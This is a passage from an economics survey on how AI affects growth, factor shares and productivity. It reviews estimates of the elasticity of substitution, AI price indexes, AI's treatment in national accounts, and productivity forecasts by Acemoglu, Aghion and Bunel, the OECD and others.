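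where β is the automated share of tasks. In the additive form, with β fixed, this condition is simply s·r ≥ δ, where s is the owners' saving rate. That rate is usually higher than the national average, so breakaway can come earlier than the average would suggest.

Suppose owners in the illustrative economy save 40 per cent of their income. Capital is worth 300 and loses 5 per cent of its value a year, while AI capital is worth 14 and loses 30 per cent. Replacing these losses costs 19.2. Owners save 16 of the 40 they earn, so workers must save at least 3.2 to cover the rest. If firms give the same AI more tasks, income from AI might rise to 20 while output falls to 98. Owners would then earn 54.3 and save 21.7, enough to replace the losses and leave 2.5 for further automation.

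Automation can thus finance itself while making the economy poorer, which Edhan and Hellman present as one of their main results. The result relies on firms continuing to use AI for work that people would do more cheaply. Competitive firms would return those tasks to workers, as they do in task models where firms choose β. Their benchmark rules this out by assuming that automation is irreversible. That assumption may suit a firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its systems, but it is harder to defend for a whole economy over many years.

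An economy stays in breakaway only if each step of automation generates enough extra saving to cover its rising cost. In the benchmark, the cost of automating another one per cent of all tasks is inversely proportional to the share that people still do, so it is five times as high at β = 0.9 as at β = 0.5. More artificial labour always increases the owners' saving. It reduces labour income, and therefore workers' saving, only if σ between people and AI is above 1/α, which is about 2.9 in the illustrative economy. Below that value, the economy can reach breakaway while workers are getting richer.

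Saving rates in the model depend only on the source of the income, and the analysis leaves out foreign lenders, so it cannot show whether a particular country could finance its own automation. Yango models how households respond to AI and finds two effects, called consumption crowding-out and capital dilution, that offset AI's productivity gain. In that model, AI raises long-run growth only when the productivity gain outweighs them.

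### Conditions for faster and accelerating growth

Trammell and Korinek sort the long-run possibilities by what AI can replace. The table gives their results for production, assuming that AI and machines keep improving at a constant rate.

| Where AI replaces people | Fixed input | Output growth | Labour's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All production, σ above 1 but finite | None | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Keep accelerating |
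| All production, perfectly | None | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| All production, σ above 1 but finite | Land | Faster, then steady | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| All production, perfectly | Land | Faster, then steady | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
| Making machines only | None | Keeps accelerating | No clear change | Keep accelerating |

Wages in the second row stagnate rather than fall because people there need no equipment. When people do need equipment, as in the additive form, better AI lowers their wages.

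The last row shows that AI can speed up growth without replacing people everywhere. Suppose that machines build machines without human help, while people and machines together make consumer goods under a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of 0.35 on machines. If the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent a year, consumption grows by 7 per cent a year and workers keep 65 per cent of the income from making consumer goods. The constant share requires σ to equal 1 in that sector. If σ were below 1, consumption could not grow past a fixed limit.

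So far the data show little sign of any of these paths. Capital and labour still appear to be gross complements, growth has not accelerated, and Trammell and Korinek find little evidence in robot and computer supply chains that machines are about to build themselves. These findings are weaker evidence about the future than they may seem, because the models in which AI speeds up research predict very little warning in economic statistics.

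AI used in research raises output by increasing TFP, or E_A, rather than by adding to the M that produces goods. Its long-run effect depends on how much each doubling of cumulative research raises productivity. If production still needs people, growth can accelerate by itself only when a doubling of research more than doubles productivity. For the American economy as a whole, the estimate that Trammell and Korinek use implies a gain of only about 26 per cent. Automating research alone would then raise long-run productivity growth from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half of it, after a possibly rapid transition. Returns look much higher for computer chips and AI software, where a doubling of research may more than double productivity. If AI automated production too, even low returns to research would lead to runaway growth until resources ran short. In Restrepo's model, automating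 research does not cause explosive growth because compute grows at a fixed rate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate a similar condition for AI research itself. Acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent, and rising.

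## Measuring AI input and estimating its elasticity

Economists chose most of the values of σ in these growth models for convenience, or borrowed them from studies of other machines. To estimate σ for AI, they need to know how much of it firms use, what it costs and how much income it earns. National accounts report none of these. Statisticians divide AI among software, computing equipment, research and data, and treat much of what firms pay for it as a running cost, like electricity.

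### AI in the national accounts

How the accounts treat AI depends on how a firm gets hold of it. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft from April, distinguish these cases:

- A firm that writes software or trains a model for its own use makes an investment, and the accounts should record an asset.
- A firm that pays a cloud company for each request to a model buys an intermediate input, so statisticians subtract the payment from the firm's value added.
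- A firm that uses rented compute to adapt a model to its own needs ends up with a lasting asset, but the accounts usually record only the fee.
- A firm that reorganises its work around AI mostly pays for this in wages, and the accounts record no asset.

Pay-per-request AI is growing fastest. The fee is in effect rent on chips and models that another firm owns, but national accounts record capital under the firm that owns it rather than the firm that uses it. The 2025 revision of the international rules for these accounts helps a little. It counts users as investors if they sign long contracts for dedicated cloud hardware and bear the operating risk, or if they hold software licences of a year or more, but it does not cover ordinary pay-per-request access.

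In the illustrative economy, AI suppliers earn 5 out of 100. Suppose 2 of this comes from AI that firms run on their own servers and 3 from AI that they rent from cloud companies. The firms using AI then have a value added of 97 and a recorded AI income of 2, so AI's share there looks like 2.1 per cent. The other 3 is recorded as income of the cloud companies. Adding the two groups together gives the correct economy-wide share of 5 per cent, unless the cloud companies have market power. In that case, part of the 3 is monopoly profit, and treating it all as the return on chips overstates AI's share.

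The misplaced income can bias estimates of σ that are based on income shares. In a CES function, when AI becomes one per cent cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of AI's income to labour's changes by σ − 1 per cent. Suppose that AI's relative price halves and firms double their spending on it from 5 to 10 while the wage bill stays the same, so the true σ is 2. If firms rent all the extra AI, the AI income in their own accounts does not change, and an economist using those accounts would estimate σ as 1. If rented and owned AI had grown at the same rate, the recorded ratio would also have doubled and the estimate would have been right. The downward bias that Bontadini and colleagues describe therefore comes from firms renting a growing share of their AI.

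They find signs of the problem in American data. The share of business income that goes to software capital, including software and AI research, has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly within the software-producing industries, which make up about 6 per cent of the nonfarm economy. Adding payments for cloud services to the capital income of the other industries narrows the gap appreciably. Those payments also cover ordinary storage and hosting, so the adjustment cannot show how much of the change is due to AI.

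Bontadini and colleagues also expect the misclassification to hold down measured productivity growth in industries that use AI when those industries' cloud spending is growing quickly. This need not happen if statisticians have a good price index. Suppose firms rent all their AI and use 10 per cent more of it. Output rises by 0.5, and the extra AI is also worth 0.5 at the old price, so the firms' value added at constant prices does not change. Their TFP correctly shows no gain, and the 0.5 appears as output of the cloud companies. If the price of AI also fell by 9 per cent and the index missed it, statisticians would see unchanged spending and record no extra AI. The 0.5 would then show up as TFP growth among the users.

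AI's share of income is still small compared with the 5 per cent in the illustration. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI applications, models, tools and AI cloud services at $72 billion in 2025, after removing double counting. That is less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Sales of AI chips, which buyers do record as investment, were about $180 billion.

### What a unit of AI costs

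Bontadini and colleagues built a price index from the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. For each model, they averaged the prices of a million input tokens and a million output tokens, which came to $45 for GPT-4 in March 2023. They gave six premium models a quarter of the normal weight and left out two, the very cheap DeepSeek R1 and an expensive professional version of GPT-5.2. The fitted price fell by 24.5 per cent a year, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 46 per cent to a rise of 6 per cent, so it does not rule out flat or rising token prices.

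Newer models also perform better, so they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This adjusted price fell by 38.5 per cent a year, with an interval from 13.7 to 56.2 per cent.

Dividing a model's price by its index score assumes that a model with twice the score is twice as good. This requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which the index lacks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". If the two models cost the same per token, GPT-5's quality-adjusted price is 13 per cent lower. If Epoch AI had set them at 30 and 50, keeping the 20-point gap, that price would be 40 per cent lower. When it launched the index, Epoch AI also found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of the tasks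 AI can complete, as METR measures it. If quality is measured by task length, a 20-point gap is roughly a 16-fold improvement, and GPT-5's quality-adjusted price is about 94 per cent lower.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that multiplying and dividing scores requires a true zero, and that even the distances between scores depend on modelling assumptions. A smaller problem is that the draft's figures imply GPT-5 scores about 30 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas it scores 15 per cent higher on the published scale, so the adjusted price probably falls faster than it should.

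*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, Epoch AI) fixes a benchmark score and tracks the cost of the cheapest model that reaches it, which avoids dividing by scores. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, that cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a graduate-level science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

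Roodman and Bye's 13-fold annual fall is a decline of 92 per cent a year, far more than Bontadini and colleagues' 38.5 per cent. Much of the gap comes from the choice of models. Bontadini and colleagues follow leading models, whose makers charge similar prices for each new generation, while Roodman and Bye switch to any cheaper model that is good enough. Releases like DeepSeek R1, which Bontadini and colleagues excluded as a shock to the market, lower the cost of reaching a fixed score. The units also differ. A question may take a few hundred tokens or many thousands, and a price per token misses any change in how many a model uses.

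The rate of cost decline also depends on how long ago a score was first reached. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a score falls 75-fold a year when it is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Studies that mix old and new scores can therefore disagree widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a second.

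Which index suits a production function depends on what firms do with AI. A firm that uses it to sort invoices can switch to the cheapest model that still sorts them, so its costs fall at something like Roodman and Bye's rate. A firm that buys the newest model each year pays nearly the same price per token and gets better work, but economists have no agreed way to measure how much better. Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the fall in the first firm's costs, because developers can train cheap models to do well on a test without making them as reliable at the job.

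A third approach is to measure the price of AI hardware. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, use the release prices of 56 AI chips since 2013 from an Epoch AI database. They run a hedonic regression, which explains each chip's price by its characteristics (here speed, memory and power consumption) and its year of release. The year effects show how much the price of a chip with given characteristics has changed. Their price index falls by 97 per cent, from 10.7 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2024, or about 27 per cent a year. The index does not capture improvements in algorithms, which are a large part of why it costs less to get a given answer from AI.

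The choice of price index affects both M and σ. Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year while wages, hours and the range of tasks AI does stay the same. Dividing spending by each price index gives a different growth rate for AI input, and the rule for income shares then gives a different σ.

| Price of AI | Fall in a year | Growth of AI input | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from leading models | 24.5% | 2.6-fold | 3.5 |
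| Chips of constant quality | 27% | 2.7-fold | 3.2 |
| Tokens divided by capability score | 38.5% | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| Cheapest model reaching a fixed score | 92% | 26-fold | 1.3 |

Bontadini and colleagues argue that missed price declines add to the downward bias in σ. This is true when σ is below 1, but missing part of a price decline moves the estimate further from 1 whether it is above or below 1. In the table, where spending rises, the indexes that fall least therefore give the highest σ. If spending had halved instead of doubling, the last row would give a σ of 0.73 and the others would give impossible negative values.

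Even when M is measured directly in compute, its growth rate depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists two growth rates for the capacity of the world's AI chips over the same year. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in operations per second, but 4.6-fold when measured by how well the chips run AI agents, which also depends on their memory and the links between them.

### A stock of AI capital

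Luduvice and Pinheiro also turn their price index into a stock of AI capital. They use the perpetual inventory method, which adds each year's investment to what is left of the previous stock:

M this year = (1 − 0.156) · M last year + investment/price index

The AI capital series starts at zero in 2012 and uses an annual depreciation rate of 15.6 per cent. Measured in 2019 dollars, the stock grows from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, or about 85 per cent a year. American information technology capital grew by about 17 per cent a year between 1990 and 2001, though from a much larger base. In 2024, AI capital was still worth less than 5 per cent of the value of the country's buildings and other structures.

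The investment figures are a weak point. They come from Stanford's AI Index, which counts money flowing into AI companies through acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings. An acquisition creates no new chips, and a start-up may spend its funding on salaries. Meanwhile, a cloud company that buys chips out of its own profits may not be counted. Dividing these sums by a chip price therefore gives a quantity that may not match the number of chips bought. The growth rate may still be roughly right, since funding and chip purchases rose together, but the $625 billion level is unreliable.

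### The Cleveland Fed production function

Luduvice and Pinheiro put AI into a function with five inputs: structures (K_S), equipment (K_E), AI capital (M), workers with a college degree (L_H) and other workers (L_U). The innermost nest combines graduates with equipment:

X = [0.676 · L_H^γ + 0.324 · K_E^γ]^(1/γ)

AI then joins this composite to make what they call the high-skill bundle:

B = [0.976 · X^λ + 0.024 · M^λ]^(1/λ)

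The outer function combines the bundle with other workers and with structures:

Y = A · K_S^0.094 · [L_U^φ + B^φ]^(0.864/φ)

Here γ, λ and φ are substitution parameters, and Luduvice and Pinheiro measure each input relative to its average over the sample. The exponents 0.094 and 0.864 leave about 4 per cent of income as profit. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.24 between graduates and equipment, which makes them strong complements, and 2.7 between the bundle and other workers. The elasticity σ between AI and the composite of graduates and equipment is 0.89, with λ at −0.118.

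The 0.024 is AI's share of the bundle's income at the sample average. Since σ is below 1, the bundle has a ceiling however much AI firms add:

0.976^(1/−0.118) = 1.23

Unlimited AI would therefore enlarge the bundle by about 23 per cent. With hours, equipment and structures fixed, output would rise by about 12 per cent. The economy would approach the ceiling very slowly, because σ is close to 1. A tenfold rise in AI input enlarges the bundle by 5 per cent and a thousandfold rise by 12 per cent.

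The estimation uses American data for 1963 to 2024 and the generalised method of moments, which chooses the parameter values that make a model's predictions fit observed facts as closely as possible on average. These facts include the ratio of graduates' pay to other workers' pay, labour's share of income, the level of output and the amount of each kind of capital. Two conditions concern AI and apply only from 2013. One requires a dollar invested in AI to earn the same return as a dollar invested in structures, after allowing for wear and falling prices. When AI gets cheaper, firms should buy more until its marginal product has fallen enough to restore that equality, and how much more they buy depends on λ. The estimation uses 22 conditions for seven parameters, and the data do not reject them.

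Diamond and colleagues showed that data of this kind cannot separate σ from biased technical progress. The method avoids this problem by assuming that every weight in the function stayed constant for the whole period. If computers have taken over more tasks since 2013, that has raised their income independently of substitution, and the estimate of 0.89 is too high.

### Computers standing in for AI

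To estimate σ, Luduvice and Pinheiro use official figures for computers and peripheral equipment in place of the $625 billion stock of AI capital, because the series for that stock is so short. They remove computers from the equipment total to avoid counting them twice. The category includes AI chips and the servers that house them, but also office laptops, printers and the servers that run payrolls and websites, which made up most of it in most years since 2013. It excludes software and trained models. Luduvice and Pinheiro use the chip price index only as an instrument, a variable that helps isolate the changes in AI's price that matter for the estimate.

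The σ of 0.89 therefore describes how American firms combined computers with graduates and other equipment. Luduvice and Pinheiro report as a sign of robustness that σ barely changes when they apply the AI conditions from earlier dates. It is 0.89 with the conditions starting in 1995, 0.92 in 2000 and 0.90 in 2005. But this stability also suggests that the estimate has little to do with AI, so it cannot be used to learn how language models differ from earlier computers.

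Dropping any one of the AI conditions leaves λ almost unchanged, but dropping the condition on relative pay, labour's share or the level of output pushes the estimate to the edge of the search range. The value of σ therefore depends heavily on how wages and output behaved over six decades.

Luduvice and Pinheiro's finding that σ for computers is below 1 is better supported than their specific estimate of 0.89. When they fix λ at values on both sides of zero and re-estimate the other parameters, the fit is best near −0.115 and clearly worse when the inputs are substitutes. They also estimate the function on 500 samples made by redrawing blocks of years from the data, and the middle 95 per cent of the σ estimates run from 0.76 to 0.95. The upper end is uninformative because the program excludes values of λ within 0.05 of zero, where its formulas break down, and that exclusion starts at σ =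 0.95. None of the samples gives a σ above 1, but this is weak evidence that σ is below 1 because each search began on the complements side.

The ceiling varies widely within that range. With the weight at 2.4 per cent, unlimited AI enlarges the bundle by 8 per cent if σ is 0.76 and by 63 per cent if it is 0.95. The 23 per cent figure follows from the estimates and is not a measured limit on what AI can do. It would also be higher with a larger weight, and the weight used here reflects the income of computers over a period that began in the 1960s.

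### A larger weight and a lower price

After setting these parameters, Luduvice and Pinheiro add households, taxes and investment, and compare the economy's long-run position before and after a permanent change.

| Change | Output | AI capital | Graduates' wage relative to other workers' (1.82 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's weight doubles, from 2.4% to 4.8% | −1.9% | +81% | 1.73 |
| AI's price halves | +1.0% | +89% | 1.85 |
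| Both | 0.0% | +245% | 1.78 |

Doubling the weight lowers output because firms in the model have to accept the change. When the price halves as well, firms build more of the AI that the larger weight requires. The combined effect on output is about 0.9 percentage points higher than the sum of the separate effects, but still lower than the effect of the price cut alone.

Most of the gain from a lower price follows from AI's income share. AI capital earns 1.3 per cent of income in the model, which is the share for computers of all kinds. Halving its price should therefore add about 0.013 × ln 2, or 0.9 per cent, to output. The remaining tenth of a percentage point comes mainly from the extra equipment and structures that firms then build. Any σ near 1 would have given much the same answer for a single halving, so the result depends far more on the share than on the elasticity.

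The price of AI may also halve many times. A halving takes a little over two years at the chip index's rate and a little over three months at Roodman and Bye's. With σ below 1, each halving adds slightly less than the one before.

Luduvice and Pinheiro repeat the experiments with AI as a substitute for the composite of graduates and equipment. The gain from halving the price falls to 0.6 per cent at σ = 1.2 and to 0.4 per cent at σ = 1.49. They explain that cheaper AI then replaces the composite instead of making it more productive. But in a normalised function, a higher σ increases the gain from a price cut because firms can move further towards the cheaper input. Their result probably differs because they solve for a new starting point at each σ, so the economies they compare begin with different amounts of AI and different AI shares. The loss from doubling the weight stays close to 2 per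 cent at all three values of σ.

### Evidence from industries

Bontadini and colleagues estimate substitution between inputs using data from nine industries in the United States and 11 European countries. They relate the change in each input's share of costs to changes in input prices, averaged over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, and allow for technical progress that favours one input everywhere. The estimates rely on differences in price changes across places, which a single country's totals don't capture.

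With only two inputs, σ is 0.54 between capital and labour. It is 0.82 between information and communications technology (ICT, which covers computers, communications equipment and software) and everything else, and 0.39 between software alone and everything else.

They then separate ICT, other physical capital, intangible capital such as research and organisation, and labour. They use the Morishima elasticity because, with more than two inputs, a change in one price leads firms to adjust all of them. This elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when the price of one of them changes by one per cent and the other prices stay the same. It can depend on which of the two prices changes, so the four inputs give 12 elasticities, all between 0.38 and 0.89. When ICT becomes 10 per cent cheaper, firms use about 6 per cent more of it for each hour of labour, so their spending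 on it falls relative to wages.

These data end in 2019, and the estimates exclude the software industry because substitution there might follow a different pattern. The data also cover ICT that firms own but not ICT that they rent, so the estimates have the downward bias described in the same draft. Recorded ICT prices in the later period fell by only 0.6 per cent a year, and the response to changes of that size is a poor guide to the response when prices fall by 38.5 per cent a year or more.

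The draft nevertheless simulates 40 years of such changes. If ICT prices fall by 10 per cent a year and other prices follow their recent trends, ICT's share of costs falls to zero within 30 years and labour's share rises. If ICT prices fall by 20 per cent a year and the prices of other intangibles by 10 per cent, labour's share rises further. Bontadini and colleagues compare ICT to agriculture, which became so productive that it now makes up a tiny part of the economy.

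The ICT share falls in the simulation because the elasticities are below 1, but it reaches zero because of the form of the equation. In this cost function, the share changes by a fixed number of percentage points for each per cent change in price, so a steady price decline subtracts the same amount every year until the share reaches zero. In a CES function with a σ of 0.6, the share would shrink by a fraction each year and never reach zero. The published elasticities imply that ICT starts at about 4.3 per cent of costs. Once it falls below roughly 1.6 per cent, which takes about 17 years, the equation implies that firms buy less ICT when it gets cheaper. A cost-minimising firm would not do that, so the later part of the simulation is not evidence about factor shares.

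The paper's more basic caution is that AI might change how firms combine tasks, as online retailing did for shops. This could push the elasticities above 1 and reverse the rise in labour's share. Estimates from past prices cannot rule that out.

### Compute and researchers in AI companies

Data from AI developers provide more direct evidence, but about research rather than the whole economy. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated how the mix of research compute and researchers responded to their relative cost. They fitted two versions of a CES function and got opposite answers about whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements.

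In the first version, research depends on total compute and the number of researchers, and the estimated σ is well above 1. Companies bought far more compute per researcher as it became much cheaper relative to salaries. In the second, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of the leading models, and the estimated σ is close to zero. Training runs for those models grew so much over the decade that experiments near their scale did not become cheap, even though compute did become cheaper.

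The two versions use the same companies and spending but measure compute in different units. Total compute is the better unit if researchers can learn how large models behave from small experiments; otherwise, frontier-scale experiments are better. Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for AI research lies between the two estimates, and four companies are too few to determine which unit is better.

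## How much extra output the models predict

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on output do so without a settled value of σ. They multiply the share of the economy that AI will affect by the cost savings there. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. Most of that variation comes from the numbers economists multiply. The explosive growth in some other models comes from a different equation.

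### Hulten's theorem

Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small productivity gain in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the gain times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. For tasks whose costs add up to GDP, this becomes

growth of TFP = (share of GDP spent on the affected tasks) × (proportional fall in their cost)

Suppose firms spend the equivalent of 2 per cent of GDP on invoicing and AI cuts that cost by 10 per cent. This frees staff and machines worth 0.2 per cent of GDP to produce other things, so output rises by 0.2 per cent. Firms may also send more invoices because each is cheaper, but for a small change this adds almost nothing, because the last invoice was barely worth sending. The gain is therefore about the cost saving times the activity's weight, which here is 2 per cent. This holds for any production function in an efficient, competitive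 economy. If the activity sells to other firms, its weight is its sales, not its value added, as a share of GDP, so the weights of all activities can sum to more than one.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the next ten years using four numbers:

- **Exposure, 20 per cent.** An earlier study had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 work tasks by how much of each AI could do. Acemoglu kept the tasks that scored above one half and weighted them by wages.
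- **Profitability, 23 per cent.** A study of computer vision found that using AI would pay in this share of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied the figure to every kind of AI.
- **Labour saving, 27 per cent.** This is the average of a 40 per cent gain in a writing experiment with ChatGPT and a 14 per cent gain among customer service staff.
- **Labour's share, 0.535.** AI saves labour costs, which are only part of the cost of a task in the exposed industries.

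The calculation is then

0.200 × 0.23 = 0.046 of GDP affected

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144 saved on the affected tasks

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

After ten years TFP is 0.66 per cent higher, which is about 0.06 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then separates tasks that AI can learn easily, which have a clear measure of success, from tasks that it can't. Easy tasks make up 72.6 per cent of the exposed work. For the rest he assumes a labour saving of 7 per cent, half the customer service figure, which lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53 per cent. He more or less admits that the 7 per cent is a guess.

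Higher TFP also makes investment more attractive. If the capital stock grows in proportion to GDP, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share. Capital's share is 0.43 for private business, so a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent raises GDP by 1.16 per cent, and a gain of 0.53 per cent raises it by 0.93 per cent.

### One input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's equation but interpret the evidence differently. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, does the same and adds a path for adoption over time. His paper is for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD work sector by sector in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. The table substitutes their numbers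 into Acemoglu's calculation one at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Exposure (Arnon) | 20% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Exposure (Aghion and Bunel) | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Profitability (Aghion and Bunel) | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour saving (Aghion and Bunel) | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Saving on all costs (Filippucci and colleagues) | 14.4% | 30% | 1.4% |
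| All of Aghion and Bunel's numbers | | | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's because they moderately increase three of his inputs, which are multiplied together. No single change raises the gain above 2 per cent by itself. They also use 0.57 for labour's share. Their gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years is 0.68 points a year, and the lowest and highest input values they consider plausible give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

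Arnon uses the same task ratings as Acemoglu but gets a higher exposure, 40 per cent instead of 20, mostly by keeping a band of tasks that Acemoglu dropped. The study that rated the tasks sorted them into five bands, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the task, and dropped that band. By the study's own definition, AI can do 50 to 90 per cent of each task in that band, so Arnon seems to have the better reading. Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent is harder to defend, because it comes from a study that rated the abilities each job needs instead of the tasks in it. It is also a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP.

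Acemoglu's profitability figure holds only if AI gets no cheaper for ten years. The computer vision study also projected that the profitable share would reach about 50 per cent in ten years if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halved every year.

The OECD economists do not multiply their 30 per cent by labour's share, because they argue that a faster task also frees the computer and the office. They replace profitability with adoption, which they expect to reach 30 to 60 per cent of American firms by 2034. The low figure is based on the spread of electricity and the high figure on the spread of mobile phones. With 35 per cent of work exposed, the average that Bontadini and colleagues attribute to the OECD, this gives 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 3.2 per cent over the decade, and 6.3 per cent with the higher adoption. That is 0.3 to 0.6 points a year, close to the 0.3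 to 0.7 for the United States in Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*. For labour productivity, which includes the effect of extra capital, the OECD range is 0.4 to 1.3 points in the United States and Britain and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Italy and Japan have smaller finance and professional services sectors, where 50 to 80 per cent of tasks are exposed, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction.

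Slow adoption makes Arnon's forecast lower than its exposure figure suggests. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, and its contribution peaks at 0.2 points in 2032. TFP is 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and nearly 3 per cent higher by 2055. By then 15 per cent of GDP is affected and the labour saving is approaching 40 per cent. Multiplying those two figures by Acemoglu's labour share gives 3.2 per cent, so the long-run forecast still comes from essentially the same equation.

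*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, uses a large multi-sector model of the world economy that includes each country's exposure to AI, preparedness and access to the technology. According to a column on the results published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, world TFP rises by 0.8 to 2.4 per cent over ten years and world GDP by 1.3 to nearly 4 per cent. GDP rises about 1.6 times as much as TFP at both ends of the range, close to the 1.75 in Acemoglu's rule of thumb. The model's extra detail therefore affects the distribution of gains among countries more than the total, which depends mainly on the assumed TFP gain.

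Two other forecasts rely on different evidence. Anthropic has used records of how people use Claude to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares the estimate with Acemoglu's. Both estimates use the same accounting framework. Usage records show what people now do with AI, which experts who rate tasks can only guess. But the records over-represent work that Claude does well, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the estimate because it sells Claude. Aghion and Bunel's second estimate uses no data on AI and instead assumes that AI will raise growth by about as much as electrification or computers did. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 per cent a year before the First World War to 3.1 per cent in 1921–32, as factories electrified, and American growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent with the spread of computers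 after 1995. These increases give a range of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for AI. Growth later fell to 1.4 per cent in Europe and 1.0 per cent in America.

### Inputs that AI progress has overtaken

The profitability figure is the most outdated. The fastest cost decline in the computer vision study was 50 per cent a year, but Roodman and Bye put the actual decline for a fixed benchmark score at 92 per cent. A language model also needs less custom engineering for each job than the vision systems in that study, so many more tasks should now pass the profitability test. That doesn't establish that 80 per cent of them would, because firms also pay for integration and for people to check the results, and those costs are not falling nearly as fast.

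The labour savings come from tools built on models of the GPT-3 generation, which helped a person through a task. AI agents now complete many software tasks on their own, and METR finds that the length of these tasks is doubling every few months. A saving of 27 per cent is too low for that work. Acemoglu also thought the estimate of 0.66 was probably too high, partly because fewer than 1.5 per cent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. A survey that Arnon cites found that 26 per cent of workers were using generative AI in their jobs by late 2024, though using AI is a much weaker test of adoption than investing in it.

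The exposure ratings have held up better because they already allowed for software that developers had yet to build on the 2023 models, and because the least exposed work is physical. AI progress has not yet changed labour's share much.

Even with generous updates, the equation limits the gain to exposure times labour's share, which is what AI would add if it did all exposed tasks with no labour cost. With Arnon's exposure, that is 0.40 × 0.535, or 21 per cent over the decade, about 2 points a year. Getting 10 per cent annual growth would require assuming that AI can do far more of the economy's work, and the formula no longer applies under that assumption.

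### When the theorem fails

Hulten's theorem uses today's shares, and a large change in costs alters them. Let s be the share of spending on the affected work, c the proportional fall in its cost, and σ the elasticity of substitution between that work and everything else. If the people and machines that AI frees can move to other work, output changes by a factor of

[(1 − s) + s · (1 − c)^(1−σ)]^(1/(σ−1))

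| Affected share and cost saving | Share × saving | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6%, 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.69% | 0.72% | 0.77% |
| 30%, 22.8% (Aghion and Bunel) | 6.8% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| 40%, 90% (for illustration) | 36% | 56% | 89% | 151% | 360% |

With Acemoglu's inputs the choice of σ hardly matters, which is a good reason to use the theorem for that forecast. In the last row AI does 40 per cent of the economy's work at a tenth of the cost, and the result depends heavily on σ. When σ is 0.5, spending shifts towards the work that AI has not made cheaper, and the affected share of spending falls from 40 to 17 per cent. When σ is 2 it rises to 87 per cent, so each further cut in cost is worth more. The simple product is too low in every column because it measures the freed inputs against the old total. If 36 of 100 inputs are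 freed, the remaining 64 can make the old output, so using all 100 raises output by 56 per cent. The gains are smaller if displaced workers stay idle, as they do in the earlier table of gains from a tenfold rise in AI input.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi derived a general correction to Hulten, which depends on elasticities, the links between industries, returns to scale, and how easily inputs move. Complementarity shrinks the effect of positive shocks and enlarges the effect of negative ones. Allowing for it almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the 1970s oil shocks. They also find that such effects took about 20 percentage points off American TFP growth between 1948 and 2014, as spending moved towards industries whose productivity grows slowly.

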